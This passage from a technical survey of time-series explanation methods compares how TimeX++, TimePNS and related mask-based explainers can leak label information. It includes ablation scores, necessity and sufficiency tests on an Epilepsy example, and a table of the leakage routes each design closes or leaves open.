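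Small distortions add much less to L_dr. Shifting each hidden reading by 0.1 from its average adds less than 0.01, but many small, coordinated shifts can be enough to change a neural network's output. Zheng and colleagues describe this danger for counterfactual explanations in their 2026 extension. There, they multiply the main changes by the mask and penalise any changes outside it. For ordinary explanations, their generator still receives the whole series and builds a new one.

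The published ablation fits this reading. The scores are AUPRC against the ground truth, with one term of the loss removed at a time:

| Version | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.891 | 0.759 |
| Without L_dr | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.069 |
| Without L_KL | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Without L_LC | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.095 |

Removing L_dr, the only term that ties the output to the masked series, ruins the masks on all three datasets. One would expect this if the generator then passed on the hidden readings regardless of the mask. Neither paper tests this explanation, though, and training could also have failed for some other reason. A simple check would be to give the trained generator random masks. If f still returned its original predictions, the generator would be bypassing the mask.

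The bottom row shows the results without L_LC, the only term in the loss that involves f. The masks on FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV are then nearly useless, as they should be. On ECG, however, the score is still 0.621, or 94% of the score with the full loss. The selector can apparently find the QRS spike from the shape of the recordings alone. Most of TimeX++'s agreement with cardiologists on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that its masks explain f.

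Hiding the masked readings from the generator would prevent it from copying them, but the selector could still encode the class in its choice of readings. If the selector showed reading 1 only for arrhythmias, a generator trained alongside it could learn to produce a typical arrhythmia whenever reading 1 is visible, and f would classify the result as an arrhythmia. The generator would then decode the selection, as the surrogate does in L2X. A safer design would train the generator beforehand on random masks, show it only the visible readings, and freeze it. Averaging f over the generator's outputs would then approximate E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which is what an ideal surrogate trained on f learns.

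TimeX++ does not need a copy of f, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage over TimeX. But ordinary gradient descent on L_LC needs derivatives of f's output with respect to its input. A hospital that could only send recordings to f and read its outputs would have to estimate these derivatives.

### Requiring necessity as well

The explainers described so far select features that are enough to produce the prediction. A code can meet that criterion when a trained network decodes it, but it should fail a test of whether f needs the visible features. If the mask leaves reading 1 visible as a code and f does not use reading 1, hiding it should leave f's prediction unchanged.

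Ma and colleagues build this requirement into TimePNS. They define the probability of necessity and sufficiency of a mask M as the probability that both

- f keeps its prediction when noise replaces everything outside M, and
- f changes its prediction when noise replaces everything inside M.

Optimising this directly would take too much computation, so TimePNS has two stages. The first trains a selector to preserve f's output when the hidden readings are replaced with noise. At the same time, an encoder and decoder learn to represent each series with a smaller set of underlying factors and to model how those factors influence one another over time.

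The next stage changes one factor at one time step, works out the effect on the other factors, converts the result back into a series and feeds it to f. The drop in f's confidence in its original class measures how necessary that factor was. Another small network learns to keep the factors with large drops, and its output helps the selector refine the mask. Changing factors instead of single readings is meant to avoid impossible series, such as a heartbeat with one reading out of place.

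TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each produced a mask for one series from the Epilepsy dataset in the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. Each mask showed half of the time steps, and f made the same prediction from that half as from the full series. Hiding that half and showing the rest lowered f's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The time steps that TimeX selected were therefore enough for the prediction but not necessary. The other half of the series may have contained the same signal, so this result does not show that TimeX had encoded anything.

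TimePNS also did best in tests of both sufficiency and necessity on three real datasets, although it is trained to optimize much the same properties. It is less clear that it agrees with ground truth better than earlier methods do. Ma and colleagues report AUPRC scores of 0.746 on SeqComb-MV, 0.919 on LowVar and 0.857 on FreqShapes, each higher than the score they obtained for TimeX++. But the scores that Liu and colleagues published for TimeX++ are higher than those of TimePNS on all three datasets.

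A necessity requirement can detect features that should not be in the mask, but not features that are missing from it. If a mask leaves out a control flow feature, hiding the features it does show may still change f's prediction, so the mask passes. The sufficiency half of the test is more likely to catch the omission, because replacing the control flow feature with noise will sometimes make f apply the wrong rule. Necessity also fails when f uses two redundant patterns, either of which is enough. Since both halves run f on artificial series, a selector can still benefit from f's odd responses to noise. Ma and colleagues say the repeated interventions are the main computational burden.

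The table shows which kinds of leakage each design prevents and which remain possible. The possible leaks in TimeX++ and with partial weights in Hide&Seek follow from the formulas, but no published experiment has tested them.

| Method | Leakage route closed | Route left open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | The predictor cannot learn a code from the selector's masks | The selector can use a feature to make its choice and then hide it; Y can enter if it is the training target | A predictor that must handle any mask; more irrelevant features |
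| SUWR | The choice of features reveals nothing beyond their values | Y can enter if it is the training target; the predictor may use different features from f | A blind opening choice; longer masks; one selector pass per step |
| Hide&Seek | The surrogate cannot recognise hidden features by a fixed filler value | The choice of features can shift the distribution of the filled-in inputs; small weights can pass on whole values; Y can enter if it is the training target | Impossible inputs and more errors when features are correlated |
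| TimeX++ | f cannot learn a code; the loss does not contain Y | The generator can pass on hidden readings or decode the mask | An extra network to train; derivatives of f |
| TimePNS | f cannot learn a code; features that f does not need count against the mask | The selector can exploit f's responses to noise; redundant features look unnecessary | A model of the underlying factors; many extra runs of f |
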